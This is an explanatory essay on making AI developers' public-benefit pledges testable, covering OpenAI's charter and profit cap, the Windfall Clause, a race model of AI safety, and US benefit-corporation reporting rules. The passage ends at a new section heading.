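# Making AI developers' public-benefit pledges measurable and falsifiable

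## What would make a public-benefit pledge testable

A public-benefit pledge is a company's public promise to use or share what it earns or makes to benefit people other than its owners and customers. AI developers have made such pledges through founding charters, gifts of shares, charitable funds and voluntary commitments to governments. Most of these pledges include no statement of what would count as breaking them.

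OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made both very broad and much narrower pledges. Its charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". In September 2025, Fidji Simo, the head of its applications business, committed the company to certifying 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 (*Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, Simo 2025).

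Anyone who can see the number of certificates issued will be able to tell whether OpenAI kept its certification pledge. Six million would be a failure. No observation could show whether OpenAI has failed its mission. The mission has no date, so OpenAI can describe any harm or exclusion today as a stage on the way, and it specifies no unit or minimum amount of benefit. OpenAI also considers the mission fulfilled if its work helps somebody else reach the same result, so it could succeed on its own terms without building AGI. The word "benefit" also has more than one meaning. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from merely having the opportunity to benefit. A free chatbot does much to provide that opportunity, but it does nothing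 directly for the two billion people who, on the figure they cite, have no internet access.

In May 2026, a jury found that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had waited too long to sue over what he saw as its abandonment of the founding mission. The nine jurors reached that finding in less than two hours, after three weeks of testimony. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they considered only whether he had sued in time, so the verdict left open what a breach of the mission would look like.

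### The basic terms

A metric is a quantity with a written rule for calculating it, so that two people with the same data get the same number. A promise can include a figure without providing a metric. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. That phrase includes a probability and a period, but OpenAI didn't say who would estimate the probability or how, so two honest people could disagree about whether the clause already applies.

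A baseline is the value used to measure change, either the starting value or an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge. A failure condition is a metric value that would break the pledge if it held on a stated date. A pledge is falsifiable if it has a failure condition that could occur and that outsiders could detect. This rules out targets the company has already met or will meet whatever it does. A verifier is a person or organization, independent of the company, that checks the reported numbers. The consequence is what the company loses, and to whom, if the failure condition is met.

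Free accounts for schools illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose a developer gives 100,000 pupils accounts that normally sell for $200 a year. The input is what the company puts in, here computing power and staff time. The company might value this input at cost, or at the accounts' total list price of $20 million, which makes the contribution look larger. The output is what the company delivers, here 100,000 accounts. The outcome is what changes for people as a result, such as how well the pupils read a year later.

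Additionality is the part of a benefit that would not have happened without the pledge. If reading scores rise by five points in schools with the accounts and by three in similar schools without them, the additional gain is two points. Counting only what is additional can also reduce the output. Simo notes that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users already pay nothing. If 60,000 of the 100,000 pupils would have used a free version anyway, the gift has brought AI to 40,000 new users, and the other 60,000 have at best gained a better product.

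### Six questions for any pledge

These terms yield six questions. The certification pledge, though far more exact than the mission, leaves most of them partly open.

1. What does the company measure? OpenAI awards two grades of certificate. Chaya Nayak, testifying for the company before a committee of the US House of Representatives, described a course certification for people who complete AI Foundations, and a full OpenAI Certification that also takes further coursework and a hands-on project. Ten million course certificates would be a much smaller achievement than ten million full ones, and the wording of the pledge fits both.

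2. What value, at what date, means failure? Ten million is clear enough. "By 2030" could mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030, and a growing programme might issue a large share of its certificates in that last year.

3. Against what baseline? The certificates were new, so the count starts at zero. The harder estimate is how many of the same people would have picked up the same skills from an employer or another course.

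4. Who produces the data, and who checks them? OpenAI issues the certificates and counts them, and its announcement names no verifier. In that announcement Simo put the reach of OpenAI Academy, the company's free learning site, at more than 2 million people. A month later, in a workforce blueprint, OpenAI (2025) put it at more than 2 million Americans. Both statements may be true, but an outsider has no way to tell.

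5. What does failure cost? Simo attached no penalty. The cost is whatever embarrassment the press and the public supply.

6. Who can change the terms? OpenAI can, alone. In the October blueprint the certificates would "help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills", a much harder thing to count, and Nayak called the 10 million a goal. The mission has moved as well. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced its wording over the years and found that in 2024 the company cut a statement of several sentences down to one, which no longer mentions safety.

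Corporate emissions targets show that a number and a date achieve little when nobody checks the outcome and failure has no consequences. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets were due in 2020. Of these, 633 reported success, 88 failed, and the researchers could find no outcome for the other 320. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and only 16 of those reports contained a plain admission such as "missing" the target. No firm issued a press release about missing its target, and the media covered three of the failures. Neither share prices nor environmental scores reacted significantly. New targets drew wide coverage and credit from rating agencies, so a firm could benefit from announcing a target without being penalized for missing it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting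 Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes how Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year came, and had by then set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

Organisations behaved differently when failure had consequences. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared ambulance services across the United Kingdom, which all had the same target of reaching 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Only in England was the target part of the government's published star ratings, which shamed failing services and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. England met the target, while the other countries missed it by wide margins.

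One comparison between countries cannot exclude other causes, but Bevan and Hamblin also describe an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers in Wisconsin published quality scores for one set of hospitals, gave a second set its scores privately, and gave a third set no scores. The hospitals with public scores made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though they lost no patients to better-rated rivals. Their managers were worried about reputation. A pledge may therefore work without a fine if people see when it is broken. The health researcher Judith Hibbard, who led the experiment, thought this requires a ranking that is widely published, easy to understand and repeated. Missed emissions targets received almost no publicity of that kind.

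### How measures go wrong

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. In 2009 the New Zealand government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Any patient who left the department in time counted as a success, so a hurried transfer just before the deadline scored as well as prompt treatment. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals and found gaming, in amounts that differed between hospitals and over time. The finding led Lines (2020), in *Games People Play*, to ask whether anyone can trust performance figures that no independent party has audited. England's ambulance record needs the same caution, because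 it relies on reported response times and Bevan and Hamblin examine evidence of gaming there.

A company can game a measure without reporting false figures. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four ways a measure can fail as a target, and the school accounts can illustrate each. First, the number of accounts was only a rough guide to learning. Second, the link between accounts and learning may hold for the first account in a classroom but not for the thirtieth. Third, schools that sign up early may do well because they are rich, in which case accounts for poorer schools will not bring the same results. Fourth, the company may open accounts that nobody uses.

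The damage depends on how far the measure can drift from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the gap between the two as a random quantity and study how their correlation changes as the measure is pushed higher. Pushing it further does nothing for the goal in the weak form of the law and harms the goal in the strong form. They prove that the result depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If large gaps are extremely rare, a very high score still tends to reflect real achievement; if they are fairly common, the highest scores may reflect mostly the gap. Free accounts look like a risky measure on this reasoning, because a company can add a million of them at little cost without anybody learning anything.

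The other standard difficulty is that people attend to what is counted and neglect the rest, even when nobody is gaming the measure. Simo concedes that retraining programmes have a "mixed record" and have not always led to better jobs or wages. Better jobs are the outcome that matters, but the pledge counts certificates. A team with a certificate target will sensibly look for the people who are easiest to certify, many of whom already know the material. New York's heart surgeons faced a similar temptation when the state began publishing death rates for bypass operations. By 1992 the state had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate in the country, but one study that Bevan and Hamblin cite found that such reporting gives hospitals a reason to turn away the patients who are hardest to treat.

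### The case for vague pledges

Some vagueness is defensible, because a company that cannot foresee its own technology may commit to the wrong number. OpenAI wrote in its charter that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". It was then publishing most of its AI research and presented this as a public good, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication later. If it had pledged to publish 80% of its papers every year, it might have had to choose between breaking the pledge and releasing something dangerous.

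Tight targets can also damage the relationships they are meant to regulate. In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) argue that health systems adopted strict measurement because they had lost trust in professionals, and that measurement has not restored that trust and may have reduced it further. Hamblin had co-written the ambulance study eleven years earlier. They would prefer broad national goals, with patients, local providers and central agencies agreeing on the measures together. This is a serious alternative for a public health service, but it transfers poorly to a company that chooses its own goal and measures, because no one else takes part in the choice.

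The law can also discourage exact promises. An exact promise gives a plaintiff something to disprove, so a company that fears accusations of greenwashing (claiming social or environmental merit that its conduct does not support) may prefer to promise little. European law has begun to reverse that incentive for environmental claims. According to the law firm De Brauw (2026), a directive treats a claim to consumers about future environmental performance as misleading unless the company has a public plan with measurable, time-bound targets and an independent expert regularly verifies the plan. The rules have applied since 27 September 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade body. They do not cover promises to share the benefits of AI, but they show that legislators can make vague claims riskier than exact ones.

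The argument from uncertainty is the strongest of the three, but it justifies less vagueness than companies usually allow themselves. A developer can keep a broad aim and still specify who will set the next target, by what date, and who will check the result. It can revise a target publicly, with reasons, before the deadline. The lawyers Dorff and Whitmer (2025) asked for a version of this in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, when OpenAI was restructuring. They wanted more detail in the new company's charter on what benefiting all of humanity means, and someone independent with the power to enforce it.

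### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion when it floated on the stock market in November 2026. It has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), but has announced no timetable for distributing the money. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has announced an initial commitment of $25 billion. These figures describe assets or announcements, not payout, which is the money a fund spends on its purpose in a year. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities preparing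 for growth but unsure how much money would reach them. Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come if the public benefit starts to cost the company money.

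## Formulas for sharing profit: OpenAI's cap and the Windfall Clause

A company can write its public-benefit pledge as a formula that sends a set portion of its profit to the public once profit passes a stated level. Such a pledge looks easy to test because accountants already calculate profit. OpenAI operated under such a formula from 2019 to 2025. Researchers at the University of Oxford drafted another, the Windfall Clause, for any AI developer to sign.

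### How OpenAI's cap worked

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and by 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own any returns beyond it. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment.

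For an investor who put in $10 million, the cap would have no effect until that stake had returned $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. If the investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million. If the share came to $900 million, the nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake. Each investor had a separate limit, so the nonprofit might be receiving money from one investor's stake while another investor was still far below the cap.

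OpenAI adopted some rules to protect the formula. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on payouts or on any other decision where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. But OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and it later did.

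### How the terms changed

The 100-times figure is the only cap OpenAI announced. The company said it would negotiate the limit with each partner and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the published number did not apply to what became OpenAI's most important backer. According to the commentator M.G. Siegler, Microsoft had rights to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recouped its investment and 49% after that. An outsider could not tell from those percentages when payments to Microsoft would stop.

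A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, pieced together what was known about the other investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investments. That was a large change in the public's favour, because the nonprofit would start collecting far sooner. With a multiple of six, for example, an investor who put in $10 million would receive at most $60 million.

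The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023) reported a later change in the other direction, under which the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten years the cap would be about 6.2 times as high, so the $10 million investor could keep $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. After 25 years it would be more than 9,500 times the investment. An investor whose total receipts start below the cap and grow by less than 20% a year would never reach it. According to the forum post, OpenAI never acknowledged the change.

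In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap and move everyone to ordinary stock. It explained, in a passage Mint reprinted, that the capped structure made sense for a future with one dominant AGI developer but "doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". The restructuring closed in October 2025. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft, venture capital firms, employees and the nonprofit now all hold regular shares that grow in proportion.

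OpenAI's explanation is weaker than it sounds. If many companies share the market, none is likely to earn its backers 100 times their money, so the cap would probably cost investors nothing. Removing it matters most if OpenAI comes to dominate the market, which is the case the cap was for. The pressure to raise capital probably explains more. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, noted that investors in the two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates.

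### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for a 26% stake and a warrant for more shares if the company's value grows tenfold. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, argued in a blog post that this ties the nonprofit's wealth to the company's success (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Critics argued that profits that should have served the public were going to investors, cofounders and employees (Fortune, 2025). The earliest backers gained most. Advisor Perspectives (2025) singled out Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel, and contrasted them with SoftBank, which was investing $30 billion at a high valuation and would need $3 trillion back to make 100 times its money.

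The size of the loss depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have limited all investors together to about $272 billion. That figure allows a rough comparison, which ignores the warrant, any later dilution of the 26%, and the nonprofit's earlier ordinary stake, reportedly about 2%.

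| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $128 billion | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

The two arrangements pay the same at about $370 billion. Below that, the nonprofit is better off with shares, so Taylor's argument holds for a moderately successful OpenAI. Above it, the old formula pays more, and the gap widens by 74 cents with each additional dollar. Mowshowitz gives great weight to the extreme cases. He quotes estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world, though OpenAI would capture only some of that. Transformer reports that Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

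The reported 20% annual rise in the cap could reverse the comparison. If it applied to every investor, Levine's $272 billion would become nearly $1.7 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit would get nothing from a $1 trillion payout made then. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners and former staff, criticizes OpenAI for disclosing neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate how much the public lost, or whether it lost anything.

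### The Windfall Clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI companies could promise in advance to give away extreme profits, according to the *Windfall Clause* reference page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), partly funded by OpenAI, turned the idea into a draft policy. A company would sign a contract with a body set up to distribute the money, agreeing to pay it a share of annual profit. That share would rise as profit passed thresholds set as percentages of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year).

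As with income tax bands, the company pays each rate only on the profit that falls within that band. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration. The dollar column assumes a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round figure close to today's.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars today | Rate owed on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
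| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with $600 billion in profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $480 billion, which is $4.8 billion, or 0.8% of its profit. A company with $3 trillion in profit would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion in the second band ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the $1.8 trillion above it ($360 billion), for a total of $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profit.

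Under OpenAI's cap, investors kept nothing above a set limit, which gave them a strong reason to want the limit raised. Under the Windfall Clause, a signatory always keeps at least half of each additional dollar, so it is always better off earning more, and the amount it owes never jumps suddenly.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory, has since reached the first paying bracket. It reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, on which it would have owed $120 million. The clause counts profit before tax, so the amount owed would have been higher. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money that year.

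The sum is trivial for Alphabet, but O'Keefe and colleagues include the 1% bracket so that signatories make small payments for years before any large ones fall due. The recipients would gain practice in spending the money, and a company that had been paying would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. Early payments also make the pledge testable now, because a signatory could already fail to make one. Without the 1% bracket, a signatory could take credit for the pledge for decades before anyone learned whether it would pay.

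The distant thresholds make the promise cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe about $488 billion annually. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost today is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. Their main legal argument also relies on this low expected cost. Directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, may give away only reasonable amounts, and they argue that a court should judge the amount by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from the options before tax, but they were a reasonable award when the board granted them.

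### How a company could keep its profit below the line

Profit depends partly on a company's own choices. OpenAI's cap counted money paid to investors, and The Economist reported that the company had kept a right to reinvest its profits. Money spent on new data centres would not count toward the cap, so a company could grow for decades without any investor reaching it. The nonprofit would then have a valuable claim but no income from it.

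The Windfall Clause bases payments on pre-tax profit, which a company can lower by spending more. Suppose a signatory expects a profit of $1.4 trillion, on which it would owe $50.8 billion. If it spends another $200 billion on research, its profit falls to $1.2 trillion and its payment to $10.8 billion. The $40 billion reduction offsets a fifth of the extra spending. The company would still lose money on worthless research, but it would have good reason to start useful projects sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's stock market value instead, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

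Moving profit to a sister company is easier to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Many American companies have cut their tax bills by leaving earnings abroad, because they owed tax only when they brought the money home. A private contract can count foreign profits in the year they are earned. A company also could not avoid paying by distributing its money as dividends, because the law requires it to allow for its debts first. This protection applies only if the pledge is legally binding.

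Selling the technology is the harder case. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a signatory would gain nothing by selling its AI system to a company outside the clause, because the sale price counts as profit. If a system worth $3 trillion sells for $3 trillion, the clause applies to that money. This argument depends on the price being fair. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post on the EA Forum, describes how the owners could get round the clause. Suppose a major shareholder privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while the market doesn't. The shareholder pushes the signatory to sell the unit at the low market price to a company outside the clause, take that company's shares as payment, and pass them on to its own shareholders. If the windfall comes, the same people benefit, but the signatory has recorded only a modest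 profit.

The threshold can also rise without anyone cheating, because it is a share of world output. Advanced AI might make that output grow very fast. If gross world product tripled, a company with a profit of $1.2 trillion would owe $8.4 billion instead of $10.8 billion, and the 20% rate would start at $3.6 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues chose this deliberately because they are concerned with one company's share of the world's wealth, but people who had lost their jobs might care more about the absolute amount.

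### Who could change the deal, and who could sue

OpenAI changed its formula before it had to pay anything under it. The only body entitled to the excess profits was the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. The people the nonprofit exists to benefit had no vote, and no investor had any reason to defend a limit on investors' returns. State attorneys general supervise charities, however, and two of them obtained conditions before letting the 2025 restructuring proceed.

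The parties to a contract can usually rewrite it if they all agree, so a Windfall Clause depends on the other party's willingness to refuse changes. If the company picks that party's directors or pays its running costs, it may readily agree to weaker terms. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the people distributing the money should have enforceable legal duties to the beneficiaries. They also raise the possibility of letting members of the public challenge the fund's management in court.

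Even an independent counterparty might win very little in court. The law student's post deals with English law, under which the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages. A judge estimates what the injured party has lost and, if the loss depends on future events, weighs the chances. If the judge regards those chances as "remote speculation", the damages are zero. A judge might find it absurd to claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of world output, even shortly before it does.

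The alternative is specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. English courts refuse to make such an order if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party, such as the buyer of the AI system. They also often refuse if money would be an adequate substitute.

The student concludes that breaking the contract might be profitable. Suppose a company expects to owe $370 billion and sells the technology first. If the counterparty has a 30% chance of recovering the full sum, the company's expected cost is $111 billion plus legal fees. By breaking the contract, it could expect to save more than $250 billion, not counting any damage to its reputation.

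The post and the discussion around it produced several repairs:

- The contract could send disputes about value to a panel of experts named in advance. The company would press for sceptics on the panel, and would always know more than the panel about its own technology.
- Both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. A court might strike this out as a penalty, since it could leave the company owing billions over something that never happened.
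- The company could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. Courts treat some shares as irreplaceable, which makes an order to hand them over more likely.
- Will Greenman, a commenter, suggested fixing the damages in the contract itself. Greenman thought this might help with a doubtful judge but expected the counterparty still to prefer an order for performance.

O'Keefe, commenting on a draft, objected that courts can undo a sale meant to cheat creditors. The student replied that the counterparty would first have to prove that the buyer had paid far too little, which would again require convincing a judge that the windfall was coming.

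The remedies problem is narrower than its title implies. The student accepts that remoteness is no obstacle once the company has earned the money and failed to pay, because the profit is then recorded in its accounts. The risk arises in the years before, when owners can move the technology while its value is still uncertain. The student also warns that the analysis may contain errors and covers only one country's law. Of the fixes, the shares seem the most promising, because the company can issue them at the start and a counterparty that already holds them does not have to prove anything about the future.

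### When companies would agree to sign

Even if a contract costs little today, investors may prefer a rival that has promised nothing. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues, whom a forum commenter quotes under the heading *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, again propose paying the charity in shares. The company could then raise money by issuing new preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits than the charity's. This would reassure investors, but it would also let the company shrink the public's portion whenever it needed cash.

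Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give a reason why companies might join anyway. They start from an existing model of a race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out every company's gains. A number called enmity measures how much a company minds losing. At 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

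When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader's best safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. More caution would let the runner-up overtake it.

A Windfall Clause makes losing less bad, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes the losers also value. Suppose the companies regard such a donation as only 20% as bad as disaster. If they have all pledged about 65% of the prize, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and it becomes worthwhile for the leader to choose full safety. Although the leader would give away most of the prize, it is now almost certain to get it, so its expected payoff, including the value it places on the donations, rises from 0.40 to 0.87.

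Bova and colleagues find that, across most of the model's range, companies have more reason to join as the race becomes more dangerous. More competitors, a closer contest and greater enmity all make companies willing to sign even when they like the causes less. In a typical two-company race, before anyone knows who is ahead, both would pledge the whole prize if they considered donating it at most about 40% as bad as disaster. Once the companies know their positions, they often have more reason to join. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, because it only loses by signing. Other leaders would like to weaken a strong clause they had signed earlier, but would still prefer it to no clause.

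O'Keefe and colleagues propose much smaller pledges than the ones in these results. Their illustrative rates take about 12% of a $3 trillion profit, and in the example above, a 12% pledge would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to about 0.44. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that sharing enough of the prize can stop companies from deploying a dangerous system just to be first. Tan would combine sharing with legal liability, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive.

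Bova and colleagues assume that the Windfall Clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, and that the winner then pays. OpenAI's cap met neither condition. It bound only OpenAI, which had to compete for investment with uncapped rivals and gave their growing number as its reason for dropping the cap. In the model, having more rivals gives a company a reason to sign, provided that those rivals sign too.

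## What benefit corporations must report, and whether they do

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025, when the company dropped its profit cap. Anthropic was already one. A PBC must report on its progress towards the public benefit named in its charter, but it owes the public no set share of its profit. More than 40 American states offer some version of the form, usually called a "benefit corporation". Companies have used it long enough for researchers to check whether they report and what the reports contain.

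### What Delaware requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders. The law sets no minimum size for this benefit. OpenAI's business kept its all-embracing mission, but a company could promise only to promote beekeeping in one county.

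Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, free of personal conflict and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board with no personal conflicts has $1 billion to invest, studies the options, and puts $999 million into data centres and $1 million into free tools for rural clinics. A stockholder who thought this neglected the named benefit would have to show that no sensible person would have approved it.

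At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement that includes the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, "objective factual information" based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. This comes close to requiring a metric, but the board picks both the objectives and the standards and can replace them before the next statement. The company does not have to publish the facts or have anyone outside the company check them.

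A PBC's charter or bylaws may commit it to more than the law requires, such as yearly statements, publication, or a third-party standard or certification. OpenAI has to report publicly every year only because of an agreement with two state attorneys general, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, an annual survey from New York University's law school.

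Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. For AI developers, the $2 million threshold is far lower. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which made 2% of the company worth about $10 billion. At Anthropic's share price in late November 2026, $2 million would buy about 23,000 shares. Going public therefore allowed many more of Anthropic's investors to sue, though they would still have to overcome the lenient test for directors. The people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue over the balancing duty, because its directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

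### The model act and Minnesota

Most other states started from a model act drafted by B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies. The act requires a company to report every year, assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard, post the report on its website and file it with the state, according to *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015). Most states adopted these terms without the filing requirement. Maine, for example, requires companies to send the report to shareholders within 120 days after the end of their financial year and to post it publicly (Maine Legislature, *Availability of annual benefit report*, 2019).

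A third-party standard is a method of judging companies developed by someone independent of the company being judged. But the company applies the method to itself, and the model act does not require anyone to audit or certify the result.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Public Benefit Corporation Act* (2014) requires the secretary of state to revoke a company's public benefit status if it does not file its annual report before 1 April. The company then has 30 days to remove the benefit label from its name, or its legal existence expires. It can regain the status within 30 days by filing the report and paying a fee, which is $540 by mail according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*. The penalty depends only on whether the company files a report with the required elements on time.

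| | Delaware | Model act | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every two years | Every year | Every year |
| Readers | Stockholders | The public | The public |
| Third-party standard | Optional | Required | Required unless the company pursues only a specific benefit |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Stated penalty for a missing report | None | None | Loss of status |
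| Shareholders who can sue over the benefit | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company | Holders of 2% | Any shareholder |
| Vote needed to leave | Majority, unless the charter sets a higher bar | Supermajority | Two-thirds |

### Companies that file nothing

Murray made an early count of benefit reports in July 2014. The sample was all 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, of which 100 were still active. Murray searched the websites of the 76 active companies that had one and wrote to the other 24. Murray sent all the messages within a week so that social entrepreneurs would have little time to hear about the count from one another and rush to produce a report.

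Murray had expected between 30% and 60% of the companies to comply. Only eight had a report, five of them in California and three in New York. Of the companies without a website, two replied that they had not written a report and 22 did not reply. Excluding those 22 raises the share with a report to about 10%.

Many of the companies were tiny, and some probably did not know the rule existed. One manager told Murray that her company had no report because it did not yet have revenue, but the rule does not exempt companies without revenue. The larger companies, such as the clothing maker Patagonia, did report, so the 8% rate is a poor guide to whether a developer with a large legal department would. But none of the four states required companies to file the report with the government or set a specific penalty for failing to produce one.

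Enforcement seems to affect whether companies report. Connor (2023), in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, describes Minnesota as the only state that effectively enforces reporting. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) lists 87 companies that filed in 2025. Four of them are marked as reinstated, so companies do lose benefit-corporation status. The list cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, because it would omit any company that missed the deadline and never paid to be reinstated.

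Nobody could repeat Murray's count in Delaware, where companies can keep their statements private and the Grunin Center could not find a public list of PBCs. The center confirmed nearly 7,000 benefit corporations in the 13 jurisdictions with usable records. The total includes more than 3,000 in Colorado, of which only about 1,000 were in good standing.

Getting companies to file reports need not cost much. Murray cites the United Kingdom's regulator of community interest companies, a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose. The regulator oversaw more than 10,000 companies with a part-time head, six staff and a budget below £300,000, or less than £30 per company, and nearly all of them reported. Murray is less sure about Minnesota's penalty, because a company that wants to give up its benefit corporation status could stop filing and avoid the shareholder vote. Minnesota lets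 shareholders demand fair value for their shares if the company intentionally failed to file, but Murray expects intent to be very hard to prove.

### Reports that measure nothing

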